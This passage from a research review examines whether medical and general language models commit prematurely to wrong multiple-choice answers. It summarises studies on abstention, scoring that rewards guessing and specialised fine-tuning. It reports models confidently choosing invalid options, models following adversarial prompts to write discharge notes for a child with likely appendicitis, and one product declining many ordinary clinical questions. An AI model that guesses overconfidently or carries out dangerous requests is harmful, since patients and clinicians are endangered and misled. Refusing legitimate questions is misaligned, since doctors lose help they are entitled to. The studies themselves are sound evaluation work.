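Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, found much the same for anchoring. They gave 68 residents cases with or without a distracting detail near the start. When the detail was present, residents who had shown more knowledge a week earlier stuck to the wrong diagnosis less often than the others, but were no slower and no less confident. They did no better than the others on cases without the detail.

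The Dutch experiments did not randomly assign knowledge, so the more knowledgeable residents may have differed in other ways, such as general ability. The bias can also be hard to produce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, another experiment with residents, tried to induce availability bias as Mamede's group had, but too few residents made the expected errors.

In Mamede's experiments, every case had a correct diagnosis, and the residents could write down any answer. Knowledge protected them by leading them to the correct one. The experiments didn't test whether a knowledgeable doctor rejects a list of only wrong diagnoses.

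### A misleading detail at the start

Researchers usually infer premature closure from a wrong diagnosis or an incomplete list of possible diagnoses. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it more directly by timing people's reading. People should read the rest of a case faster if a misleading detail makes them settle on an answer early, and more slowly if it leaves them undecided between two diagnoses.

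Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases. Four had no misleading detail, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. For example, one patient with cirrhosis had had prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which could lead a student to diagnose a recurrence. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and a computer recorded the time spent on each.

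| Misleading detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors matching the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The students read significantly faster only when the misleading detail came first, as expected with premature closure. But a late detail caused nearly as many matching errors, even though the students had already read most of the case by then. Much of the harm from misleading details therefore seems to occur even when students don't stop reading early.

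Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that faster reading doesn't prove premature closure. The students may have kept looking, but only for evidence that confirmed their first idea. The instructions also told them to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which could have encouraged the error under study. The participants were students working from written cases, so experienced doctors with real patients might behave differently.

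The paper nevertheless stresses missing knowledge as a reason people are open to bias. The students knew little about these diseases, scoring only 0.27 without any misleading detail. But the experiment didn't measure each student's knowledge or compare students who knew more with those who knew less. The paper bases its claim about knowledge on the earlier experiments by Mamede and Schmidt, who are also among its authors.

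The residents in Mamede's 2024 experiment slowed down when a case contained a distracting detail, whereas these students sped up. Perhaps the residents knew enough to notice that something didn't fit, but the instruction to hurry could also explain the difference. An experiment that varied both knowledge and time pressure could separate these explanations.

### Recognising unfamiliar categories

A similar idea exists in machine learning. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2022), Vaze and colleagues tested image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, on pictures from categories missing from the training data. Classifiers that were more accurate on familiar categories were generally also better at telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Standard classifiers with improved ordinary training often matched methods designed to detect unfamiliar pictures.

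This suggests that a classifier that is accurate on its own categories is also good at recognising what lies outside them. But Vaze and colleagues measured whether unfamiliar pictures received lower scores than familiar ones, without requiring the classifier to abstain. A classifier with no minimum score for answering can score every unfamiliar picture below every familiar one and still assign each unfamiliar one to a category. Its false-action rate would be 100% by the measure this report uses for language models.

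No-valid-option items also differ from unfamiliar pictures, which show something the classifier never learned. When the right option is removed from a medical question, the model may have learned the missing diagnosis and only need to detect that it isn't listed. Better knowledge should make this easier, but only if specialization adds such knowledge and the model uses it to reject wrong answers.

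### Whether specialization adds knowledge

Fine-tuning a model on questions from a medical specialty can raise its exam scores without teaching it much about that specialty. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 24,000 medical exam questions into 15 specialties. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of the six most common specialties and tested every version on all six.

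Before fine-tuning, the general model Llama 3.1 8B answered 64.0% of the cardiology questions correctly. Fine-tuning on cardiology raised this to 69.3%, and fine-tuning on neurology raised it to 69.9%. With only 80 cardiology questions in the test, a gap of 0.6 points is too small to be meaningful, but the cardiology version should have had a clear lead if it had learned a lot of cardiology. According to the paper's text, none of the six versions of this model was the best in its own specialty, but in the paper's results the neurology version was the best at neurology, by less than a point.

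The cardiology training questions did cover relevant material. On average, training and test questions shared 63.4% of their specialty terms within a specialty and only 32.8% across specialties. Fine-tuning on any one specialty raised the probability the model gave to medical terms from all six specialties. Yan and colleagues therefore suspect that fine-tuning mostly shifts a model toward medicine in general and helps it use knowledge it already has.

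The Brazilian residents' training had a more specific effect. After a look-alike case, residents trained on jaundice did better on that group of diseases than residents trained on diarrhoea, and the reverse was true for diarrhoea. If fine-tuning doesn't give a model a similar advantage, there is less reason to expect it to protect the model in the same way. Yan and colleagues isolated the effect of fine-tuning by testing the same model before and after it, but they measured only accuracy and didn't test whether the model could reject every option.

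Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, measured something closer to rejection. They compared medical models with general chat models from the same families, using tests that were probably absent from the medical models' training data. One test had 347 multiple-choice questions about cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Another, LongHealth, asked about long, fictional patient records, and part of it checked whether a model could recognise that the record didn't contain the answer.

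| Model | NEJM cases | Questions about a record | Recognising missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, general | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B, medical | 74% | 80% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, general | 64% | 68% | 56% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B, medical | 30% | 38% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, general | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| BioMistral 7B, medical | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| JSL-MedMNX 7B, medical | 47% | 53% | 52% |

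Medical training did not reliably add usable knowledge. OpenBioLLM 8B and BioMistral did worse than their general-purpose counterparts on the NEJM cases, and the other two medical models did about the same. Some older medical models did better than their counterparts. Med42, for example, scored 56.5% on the NEJM cases, compared with 43.5% for the general-purpose Llama 2 70B.

The larger OpenBioLLM's result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that knowledge protects, because the model answered questions about as well as the general model but was much worse at recognising missing information. JSL-MedMNX became worse at answering questions about records but better at recognising when the answer was missing. The ability to recognise missing information therefore doesn't simply follow accuracy. The abstract of the journal version, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the effectiveness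 of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, also reports that the medical models were more prone to hallucinate, or make things up.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of medical training. Dorfner and colleagues used the developers' own chat versions as the general models. A medical model built from a version not yet trained as an assistant would differ from the chat version in both medical training and general assistant training. Some of the ability it appears to have lost may be ordinary assistant behaviour that it never learned.

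These models are also old for this field, and newer ones may lose less ability when specialized. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares Google's medical model MedGemma with general Gemma 3 models of the same size and reports only minor losses on general tests. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both results suggest that specialization need not damage a model as badly as it seems to have damaged OpenBioLLM 8B, though neither concerns the rejection of wrong answers.

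### Commercial medical tools

In June 2026, Oermann and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three leading general models. The study drew wide attention, and Dennstädt's news report in *Medicine* gives the main results.

| System | MedQA accuracy | HealthBench score (0 to 100) | Doctors' rating of answers (1 to 4) |
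|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The first two tests used 500 items each. For the ratings, physicians who did not know which system had written each answer judged answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked an AI system in their daily work. The ratings are stronger evidence because the general models might have seen MedQA or HealthBench answers in training.

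The results are disputed. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging serious flaws in the method and an undisclosed conflict of interest, while Oermann and colleagues stand by their study. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models. The company helped develop and carry out the preprint's data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

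Even if the original results hold, they show little about what specialization does to a model, because the products are proprietary and nobody outside the companies can compare them with the models they were built from. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models didn't beat several general ones, but this result calls for the same caution because the general models also differed from the medical ones in age and scale.

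UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, so a specialised product can decline more often than a general one. But this may reflect rules the company added, and the study had no set of unanswerable questions to show whether the product declined the right ones.

### Knowing the answer and rejecting the others

A model that knows the answer might still fail to reject the remaining options when the right one is missing. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, separated this failure from ignorance. They gave each model the original questions three times and kept only those it answered correctly every time. They then removed the right option and measured how often the model picked a wrong one.

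The researchers took most of their questions from a mathematics test with ten options per question, because mathematical answers are easier to check than most. They filtered out questions where a remaining option was ambiguous or might also be right, which left 1,118. The instructions told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. A right answer scored 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0, so answering had a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded 20%. A model that has worked out the answer and found that it isn't listed should give every remaining option a probability far below 20%.

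| Model and test | Accuracy on original questions | False-action rate, all questions | False-action rate, reliably answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mathematics | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, mathematics | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, mathematics | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, mathematics | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, many subjects | 94.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
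| Qwen3-8B, many subjects | 75.9% | 40.3% | 32.7% |

Every model, including five others tested in mathematics, had a lower false-action rate on the reliably answered questions, so knowing the answer seems to help a model reject wrong options. But even on these questions, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option about one time in eight in mathematics and more than two times in five across subjects.

The results also give limited support to the pattern that Vaze and colleagues found in image classifiers. Across the nine models tested in mathematics, accuracy on the original questions has a correlation of about 0.83 with abstention after the correct option was removed. The correlation falls to about 0.02 without GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model on both measures. Most of the other models have such similar accuracy that a moderate link would be hard to see, but among these strong models, small differences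 in mathematical knowledge do little to predict how well a model rejects a list with no correct option.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than the penalty. When Kim and Jung explained the scoring to GPT-5-mini but did not mention that the list might lack a valid answer, its false-action rate on reliably answered questions rose from 12.8% to 23.5%. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points barely affected either model. Because the models' knowledge was the same under both sets of instructions, much of the difference must come from how they used it.

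A defender of the knowledge view could reply that answering correctly three times doesn't prove that a model knows the answer. Kim and Jung cite earlier work suggesting that models may pick the least wrong option on a list. A model that does this can score well when the right option is listed, even if it couldn't solve the problem without the list. If so, some of the false actions still come from missing knowledge, particularly about why the other options are wrong. That knowledge is close to what Mamede's residents practised. Asking each question without options first would help identify which answers a model can produce unaided.

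The high rates across subjects should also be read with some caution. That test used only 340 questions and two models, and removing the right answer left three options instead of nine. Outside mathematics, a remaining option is also more likely to be partly defensible.

Kim and Jung tested only general models, so their results don't show the effect of specialization. Their method could be adapted to measure it by taking questions that a specialized model and its base model both reliably answer correctly, removing the correct options, and comparing the two models' false-action rates. A higher rate for the specialized model would be hard to attribute to missing medical knowledge, since both models had answered the same questions correctly.

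## The view that scoring and training format cause it, not the domain

A third view is that models commit early because training and tests reward them for picking an answer, whatever the subject. A medical model would then commit early for the same reason as a general model or one trained on tax law. In Kim and Jung's tests, GPT-5-mini sometimes picked a wrong option on questions it could reliably answer, and telling it that the list might lack a valid answer nearly halved these errors. Neither narrow expertise nor missing knowledge explains that result well.

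### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, compare language models to students who guess on exams because a blank answer earns no points. Students learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers still judge language models mostly by exams.

Kalai and colleagues imagine two similar models, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that both know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. The guessing model gets about 10 of the other 40 right and scores about 70, while the careful model scores 60. The guessing model also makes about 30 mistakes and the careful one makes none, but a test that counts only right answers doesn't deduct points for mistakes.

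Test scores don't change a model's weights by themselves, but they can affect training in two ways. The first is through reinforcement learning. If the grader gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guesses earn more than abstentions, so training makes guessing more likely. The second is through developers' choices. Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that developers choose data, model designs and algorithms partly by the scores they produce. A version that abstains more would tend to lose these comparisons, even if nobody wanted a model that guesses.

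The 2025 paper also reviewed ten popular tests. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up facts.

An experiment in the 2026 paper shows how selection by score could work. The researchers used a simple method for reducing errors on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

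| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with the check | Average score at a penalty of 1, normal | Average score at a penalty of 1, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when wrong answers lost a point. A developer who ranked versions by accuracy would therefore drop the check, while one who penalised errors would keep it. The experiment doesn't show that any company has rejected a safeguard because it lowered accuracy.

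The researchers also tried writing the scoring rule into each question. The models abstained more when the rule favoured caution more strongly, but not enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Because they kept guessing even when the rules made it a losing strategy, their guessing can't just be a sensible response to exam scoring. Training may have made it a habit, as this view predicts. But a model that overestimates its own accuracy would behave the same way, whatever the cause of its overconfidence.

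### What happens before and after reinforcement learning

Scoring can't fully explain false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces some even if every sentence in the training text is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

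Pretraining also tends to produce good calibration, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often things occur. OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. These charts are better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated models because they follow one model through training. But GPT-4's reinforcement learning used people's ratings of its answers, so the charts don't show that right-or-wrong scoring caused the change.

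They also cover only the probabilities of the listed answers, A to D. A model can be well calibrated on such questions and still have no way to express that all four answers are wrong. If it has to divide 100% among four wrong diagnoses, at least one will get 25% or more.

This suggests a second possible cause, the training format, which fairer scoring would not change. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on four-option medical questions and deducts a point for every mistake. The model can learn to say "I don't know" when no option stands out, but it gets no practice rejecting all four. Because the right answer is always listed, the model can also learn to rule out three options and choose the fourth, which gives a wrong answer when none of the options is valid.

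Kalai and colleagues address scoring and don't test this effect of the question format. The two causes need different remedies. Penalties for mistakes discourage guessing, while training questions with no valid option would teach a model that all the listed options can be wrong.

### General models on medical questions

Handler and colleagues found that general models also commit early, as we would expect if the domain isn't the cause. Besides MedQA, they used 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a test that draws on more than 60 medical schools across Africa and reflects local diseases and resources. They removed the right answer from half of these questions as well. The table shows the false-action rates under ordinary instructions and a "safety prompt", which told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

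| Model | MedQA, ordinary | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

Each model's rates on the two tests differed by at most four points under the ordinary instructions. MedQA is much older and more widely used than the other test, so models have probably seen more of its questions in training. The similar rates make it less likely that familiarity with particular questions explains the errors.

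The safety prompt cut the average from about 70% to 48% on both tests without changing any model's weights or knowledge. In the four models other than Grok 3, accuracy on intact items fell by an average of only one percentage point, so their additional abstentions were mostly on questions that had no right answer. This means they had some information about which lists were flawed and hadn't been using it. Grok 3 improved more but also lost accuracy on intact items, so part of its improvement came from answering less often in general.

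A rate of 48% is still high for models told to abstain when in doubt. Training could have made the habit too strong for a prompt to remove, or the models could have been wrongly confident in the options they picked. The false-action rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Models also committed early when they had no list of options to choose from. In the HealthBench conversations, Handler and colleagues counted between 21% (GPT-5.4) and 45% (DeepSeek R1) of each model's responses as premature closure. The rate was 73% to 96% when a question was vague but seemed harmless, compared with 5% to 36% when it was vague and possibly urgent. Handler and colleagues suggest that training may contain more examples of responding to danger signs than of responding to missing information. That explanation would fit the view that training is responsible, but they didn't test it. Their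 ordinary instructions for these conversations asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged the models from asking questions.

Physicians wrote another 191 questions to provoke unsafe answers. The models gave inappropriate guidance on 59% to 91% of them, and on more than half even with a safety prompt. One question described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied both with and without the safety prompt, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. This is an odd example of premature closure, because a model that names appendicitis has reached a sensible diagnosis and its mistake is carrying out a dangerous request.

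The models also ranked differently across kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest false-action rates on the multiple-choice tests but the lowest rate of inappropriate guidance on the adversarial questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on multiple choice but second worst on HealthBench. This pattern fits better with tendencies that depend on the form of the task than with a single general tendency to commit early, although the instructions and the definitions of an error also differed.

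### Rejecting the list or admitting ignorance

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested how much the wording of the option for not picking a listed answer matters. They gave 17 general models questions from MedQA, from Indian medical entrance exams and from difficult clinical cases published in the medical journal *JAMA*. In different versions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", so that phrase was the only acceptable choice.

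On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose the correct answer 78.5% of the time when it was listed. When "None of the Above" replaced the correct answer, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 50.7% of cases. When the replacement was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it in only about 25% of cases, no better than random guessing among the four choices. It chose "I need assistance" in about 20% of cases when that was the replacement.

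Guo and colleagues think models avoid options that give them less authority. Exam scoring may be a simpler explanation. "None of the above" is sometimes the right answer to an exam question, so a model can earn credit for it in training, but "I don't know" is almost never right. "I don't know" would also be false for a model that knows the missing diagnosis, as in the earlier appendicitis question. This gives the model a reason to hesitate over the phrase, but it doesn't justify picking a wrong diagnosis.

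The researchers then offered both phrases together, with instructions to choose "None of the Above" if the model could rule out every option and "I don't know" if it was unsure. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Across all 17 models, the average was 5% to 9% on the three sets of questions, while 52% to 71% of answers were wrong, so most of the models should have chosen "I don't know" far more often.

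Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and rejection the "humility deficit" and report that it widens as models get larger. Their results for the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options are a reason to interpret this finding cautiously.

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Picked the right answer when listed | Chose "None of the Above" when it wasn't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
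| Gemma 3 (1) | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3 (4) | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3 (32) | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o (undisclosed) | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (undisclosed) | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The gap between accuracy and rejection can widen even when rejection improves. The largest Gemma model rejected flawed lists more often than the smallest, and the gap grew only because accuracy rose faster. The smallest Llama model had almost no gap because it did about as well as random guessing on both tasks. From the 8 to the 70 billion parameter Llama model, rejection did get worse, falling by 11 points while accuracy rose by 15. The gap hardly changed among the Qwen 3 models. Guo and colleagues write in their discussion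 that GPT-5.2 had the lowest rejection rate, but in their results for these cases it had the highest of all 17 models.

A model can become much more accurate without a matching gain in rejection, which counts somewhat against the view that knowledge protects against premature answers. But this doesn't show that making a model larger makes it less cautious.

These figures come from tests in which the models had to answer immediately. Letting them reason step by step raised the average rejection rate by 8.5 points on the Indian exam questions but by only 2.4 points on the *JAMA* cases.

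Guo and colleagues attribute premature answers to reinforcement learning from human ratings, which can teach a model to please users by giving them an answer. They did not test this explanation, because they used only models already trained as assistants and did not compare them with the same models before that training.

### When the missing piece is information

Deleting an answer is an artificial way to make a question unanswerable, since doctors more often lack a fact about the patient. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Knowing When to Abstain* by having a language model remove the details needed to answer medical exam questions. They kept the original options and added one for abstaining.

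Human annotators checked some of the altered questions and judged abstention appropriate in 77.55% of them. The tested model abstained in only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that it rarely abstained unnecessarily.

That last figure is no evidence that the model can tell which questions call for abstention. The three percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on 7, 5 of them appropriately. A model that abstained on 7 questions at random would also be right about 5 times. Seven abstentions are too few, however, to rule out that the model has some ability to tell.

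Adding an option to abstain generally increased the models' measured uncertainty much more than removing essential information did. A careful doctor should become more uncertain when a test result is missing than when an answer option is added. Using larger models or including worked examples in the prompt helped little. Again, the models' behaviour depended heavily on the form of the question, and the study didn't isolate the effect of specialization.

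### Why leading models differ so much

General models differ greatly in how often they guess, which suggests that guessing is not just a property of language models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience because it thought existing tests encouraged models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals.

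The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's wrong or declined answers that are wrong. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, this rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues gives one reason this is possible. A model that has no knowledge of Māori can respond that it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to assess whether it has enough to answer.

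Comparing models from the same company is more informative. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate 38 points lower. Yet the two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly, 56% and 55% according to Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI's own results show an even larger contrast. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues compare the older o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

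| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model on a test that counts only right answers, but it would score 47 points lower if each wrong answer subtracted a point. The newer model gave only slightly fewer right answers and about two-thirds fewer wrong ones.

In both pairs, how often the model guessed changed a lot, while its accuracy hardly changed. Developers' choices are the most plausible explanation, since little else differs between successive models from one company. But the companies haven't published enough about their training to show which choices mattered. They may have changed the scoring, added examples of abstention, or done something unrelated that happened to make the model more cautious.

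Comparisons between companies' models are weaker evidence. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so each model's rate covers a different set of questions. It also counts confident mistakes and blind guesses the same way. A low rate on factual questions also doesn't guarantee that a model will reject a flawed list of diagnoses, since the list itself encourages picking one.

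### Whether a second-best answer is a mistake

The most serious objection to the medical tests is that some of them may penalize good judgement. Suppose a question describes a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lungs and asks for the best next test, and the expected answer is a CT scan of the lung arteries. If the tester deletes that option, the remaining ones may include a ventilation-perfusion scan, which doctors use when a patient can't have the CT. A model that picks this scan has made a reasonable choice, but the false-action rate counts it as a failure.

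The problem is smaller when a question asks for a diagnosis. Deleting the correct diagnosis from the options usually leaves only diseases the patient doesn't have, though a broader or closely related diagnosis may still be partly right.

How much weight the objection deserves depends on how each study screened its questions.

| Study | How the researchers altered the questions | Check on the altered questions |
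|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" | A clinician reviewed all 100, and 68 remained |
| Handler and colleagues | Deleted the right answer | None described |
| Guo and colleagues | Replaced the right answer with a phrase such as "None of the Above" | None, and they say they did not examine how close the wrong options were to the truth |
| Machcha and colleagues | Removed essential information | Annotators judged a sample, and found abstention appropriate in 78% |
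| Kim and Jung | Deleted the right answer, mostly from mathematics questions | Filtered out questions with an ambiguous or possibly right option left |

Among the medical studies, the one by Bedi and colleagues best answers the objection, because a clinician had checked that rejection was correct. Models still did worse on the altered questions, by up to 38% according to Guo and colleagues, so defensible second-best answers can't account for all of the failures. But the check removed nearly a third of the questions, so a study without one could contain many unsound questions.

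Suppose that 32% of the MedQA items Handler and colleagues used were unsound, the share that Bedi and colleagues dropped, and that every model picked an answer on all of them. The average false-action rate of about 71% on MedQA would then mean a rate of about 57% on the sound items. Under the safety prompt, the average could be as low as 23%, and Grok 3's rate could be zero. These are rough, worst-case figures. The main finding would still hold under ordinary instructions, but it is much less certain how often the models still fail under the safety prompt.

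The objection has more force against the *JAMA* results, because those cases all ask what the doctor should do next. Guo and colleagues' data also suggest that the best model, GPT-5.2, is prone to choosing particular wrong options. When a case listed three wrong options and "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 picked a wrong one 49% of the time. When it listed only one of the three, chosen at random, GPT-5.2 picked it 16% of the time, a third as often. This would happen if about half the cases had one tempting wrong option and the model chose it whenever it appeared. A general reluctance to choose "None of the Above" should have caused more errors when only one wrong option was listed.

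A tempting option may be medically defensible or only superficially similar to the right one, and a clinician would have to review the cases to tell which. The weaker models, though, seem to have a more general problem. Across all 17 models, the average rate of wrong picks was already 44% when the list had a single wrong option.

Mathematics avoids most of this difficulty, since a number close to the right answer is still wrong. The stronger models in Kim and Jung's study had much lower false-action rates in mathematics than Handler and colleagues found in medicine, which fits the idea that unsound items inflate the medical rates. But these models still picked some wrong options, so early commitment also occurs outside medicine and on questions where no second-best answer is defensible.

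### What specialization could still add

The results for general models show that medical specialization isn't necessary for early commitment, but it could still make it more likely. Smoking, for example, isn't necessary for lung cancer but greatly raises the risk.

A developer who specialises one of Handler and colleagues' five models would start from a false-action rate between 55% and 81% on MedQA. Medical training could raise that rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. A final rate of 75% would be clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's starting rate but slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7's. A high starting rate can also hide harm, because a model that already picks an answer on 81% of flawed lists can get at most 19 points worse.

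If scoring and training format cause premature commitment, there is still reason to expect some harm from specialization. Developers often specialize a model by training it on thousands of exam questions that always list a right answer, and on this view such training causes the problem. A medical model could well commit prematurely more often than its base model, because of the exam questions rather than the medical content.

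An experiment could separate the effect of exam format from the effect of medical content by using three copies of one general model. Researchers would fine-tune the first on medical exam questions and the second on law exam questions, and train the third further on medical textbooks. They would then test the original and all three copies on the same medical questions, with and without a valid option. If the exam format causes premature commitment, both exam-trained copies should become worse at recognizing when no option is valid, while the textbook copy should stay close to the original. If learning medicine causes it, the textbook copy should get worse and the law copy should not.

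## Whether specialised models are worse at rejecting every option

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, and even simpler tests of a model before and after specialisation are rare. Most studies that include a medical model compare it with whichever general models were popular at the time. The few that include its base model have other problems, and their results are inconsistent.

### MetaMedQA

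The best-known medical test of the ability to reject every option is MetaMedQA, which Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Griot's thesis, *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models into Electronic Health Records*, describes it in more detail.

The researchers combined 1,273 MedQA questions with 100 questions about the Glianorex, an organ they made up. They checked the MedQA questions by hand and found 52 that nobody could properly answer, such as one about a photograph that wasn't supplied. They also altered 125 randomly chosen questions, usually so that no listed answer was right. They then added two options to every question, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". In the finished test, the original answer is still right for 1,096 questions, "None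 of the above" is right for 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" is right for 162.

One sound altered question lists seven patients' breathing rates and asks for the mode, the most common value. Three patients originally had a rate of 32. The researchers changed two of these to 31, so the most common values are now 23 and 31, and neither is an option. Another question asks which receptor the HIV drug maraviroc affects, and the researchers changed the expected answer from gp120 to "gp240". A test-taker could take this for a misprint and pick it anyway, which would be a poor example of premature closure.

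The main measure is missing-answer recall, the share of the 115 items on which a model chose "None of the above". Like the false-action rate, it means little without the results on intact items.

The researchers tested twelve models that were popular in June 2024. Software forced each model to reply with only a letter and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, so the models couldn't work through a question in writing first. Two of them, Meerkat 7B and internistai 7B, which Griot's team had trained, were medical models built from Mistral 7B, which was also tested. Both were more accurate than Mistral 7B, but they differed sharply from each other in how often they rejected every option.

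Neither Mistral 7B nor the medically trained internistai chose "None of the above" in any of 1,373 questions. Mistral's recall was already zero, so the test couldn't have detected whether medical training made internistai even more reluctant to choose it. But internistai gained accuracy without starting to reject lists with no correct option, which is weak evidence against the view that knowledge helps models reject them.

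Meerkat, a medical model, chose "None of the above" 295 times, on 21.5% of the questions, far more often than its base counterpart. Its recall was the third highest of the twelve models, behind Yi 1.5 9B and GPT-4o, but most of its rejections were wrong. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" on 53 (46%) of the 115 questions where it was the right answer. Meerkat's recall was no higher, so at least 242 of its 295 choices fell on questions where another answer was right. Up to 162 of those could have been the unanswerable questions, where rejecting the list is a more forgivable mistake. At least 80 were intact questions, where the list contained the right answer.

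Meerkat had clearly learned to choose "None of the above", but it is less clear whether it had learned when to do so. A model that chose that option on a random 21.5% of questions would get about 25 of the 115 items right. Griot suggests that the change may come from Meerkat's training data, which included five-option questions and covered a wider range.

Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of medical training. Mistral 7B is only pretrained, while both medical models were also trained to follow instructions and answer questions. Some of the difference between Meerkat and Mistral could come from that more general training.

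### Recall and accuracy

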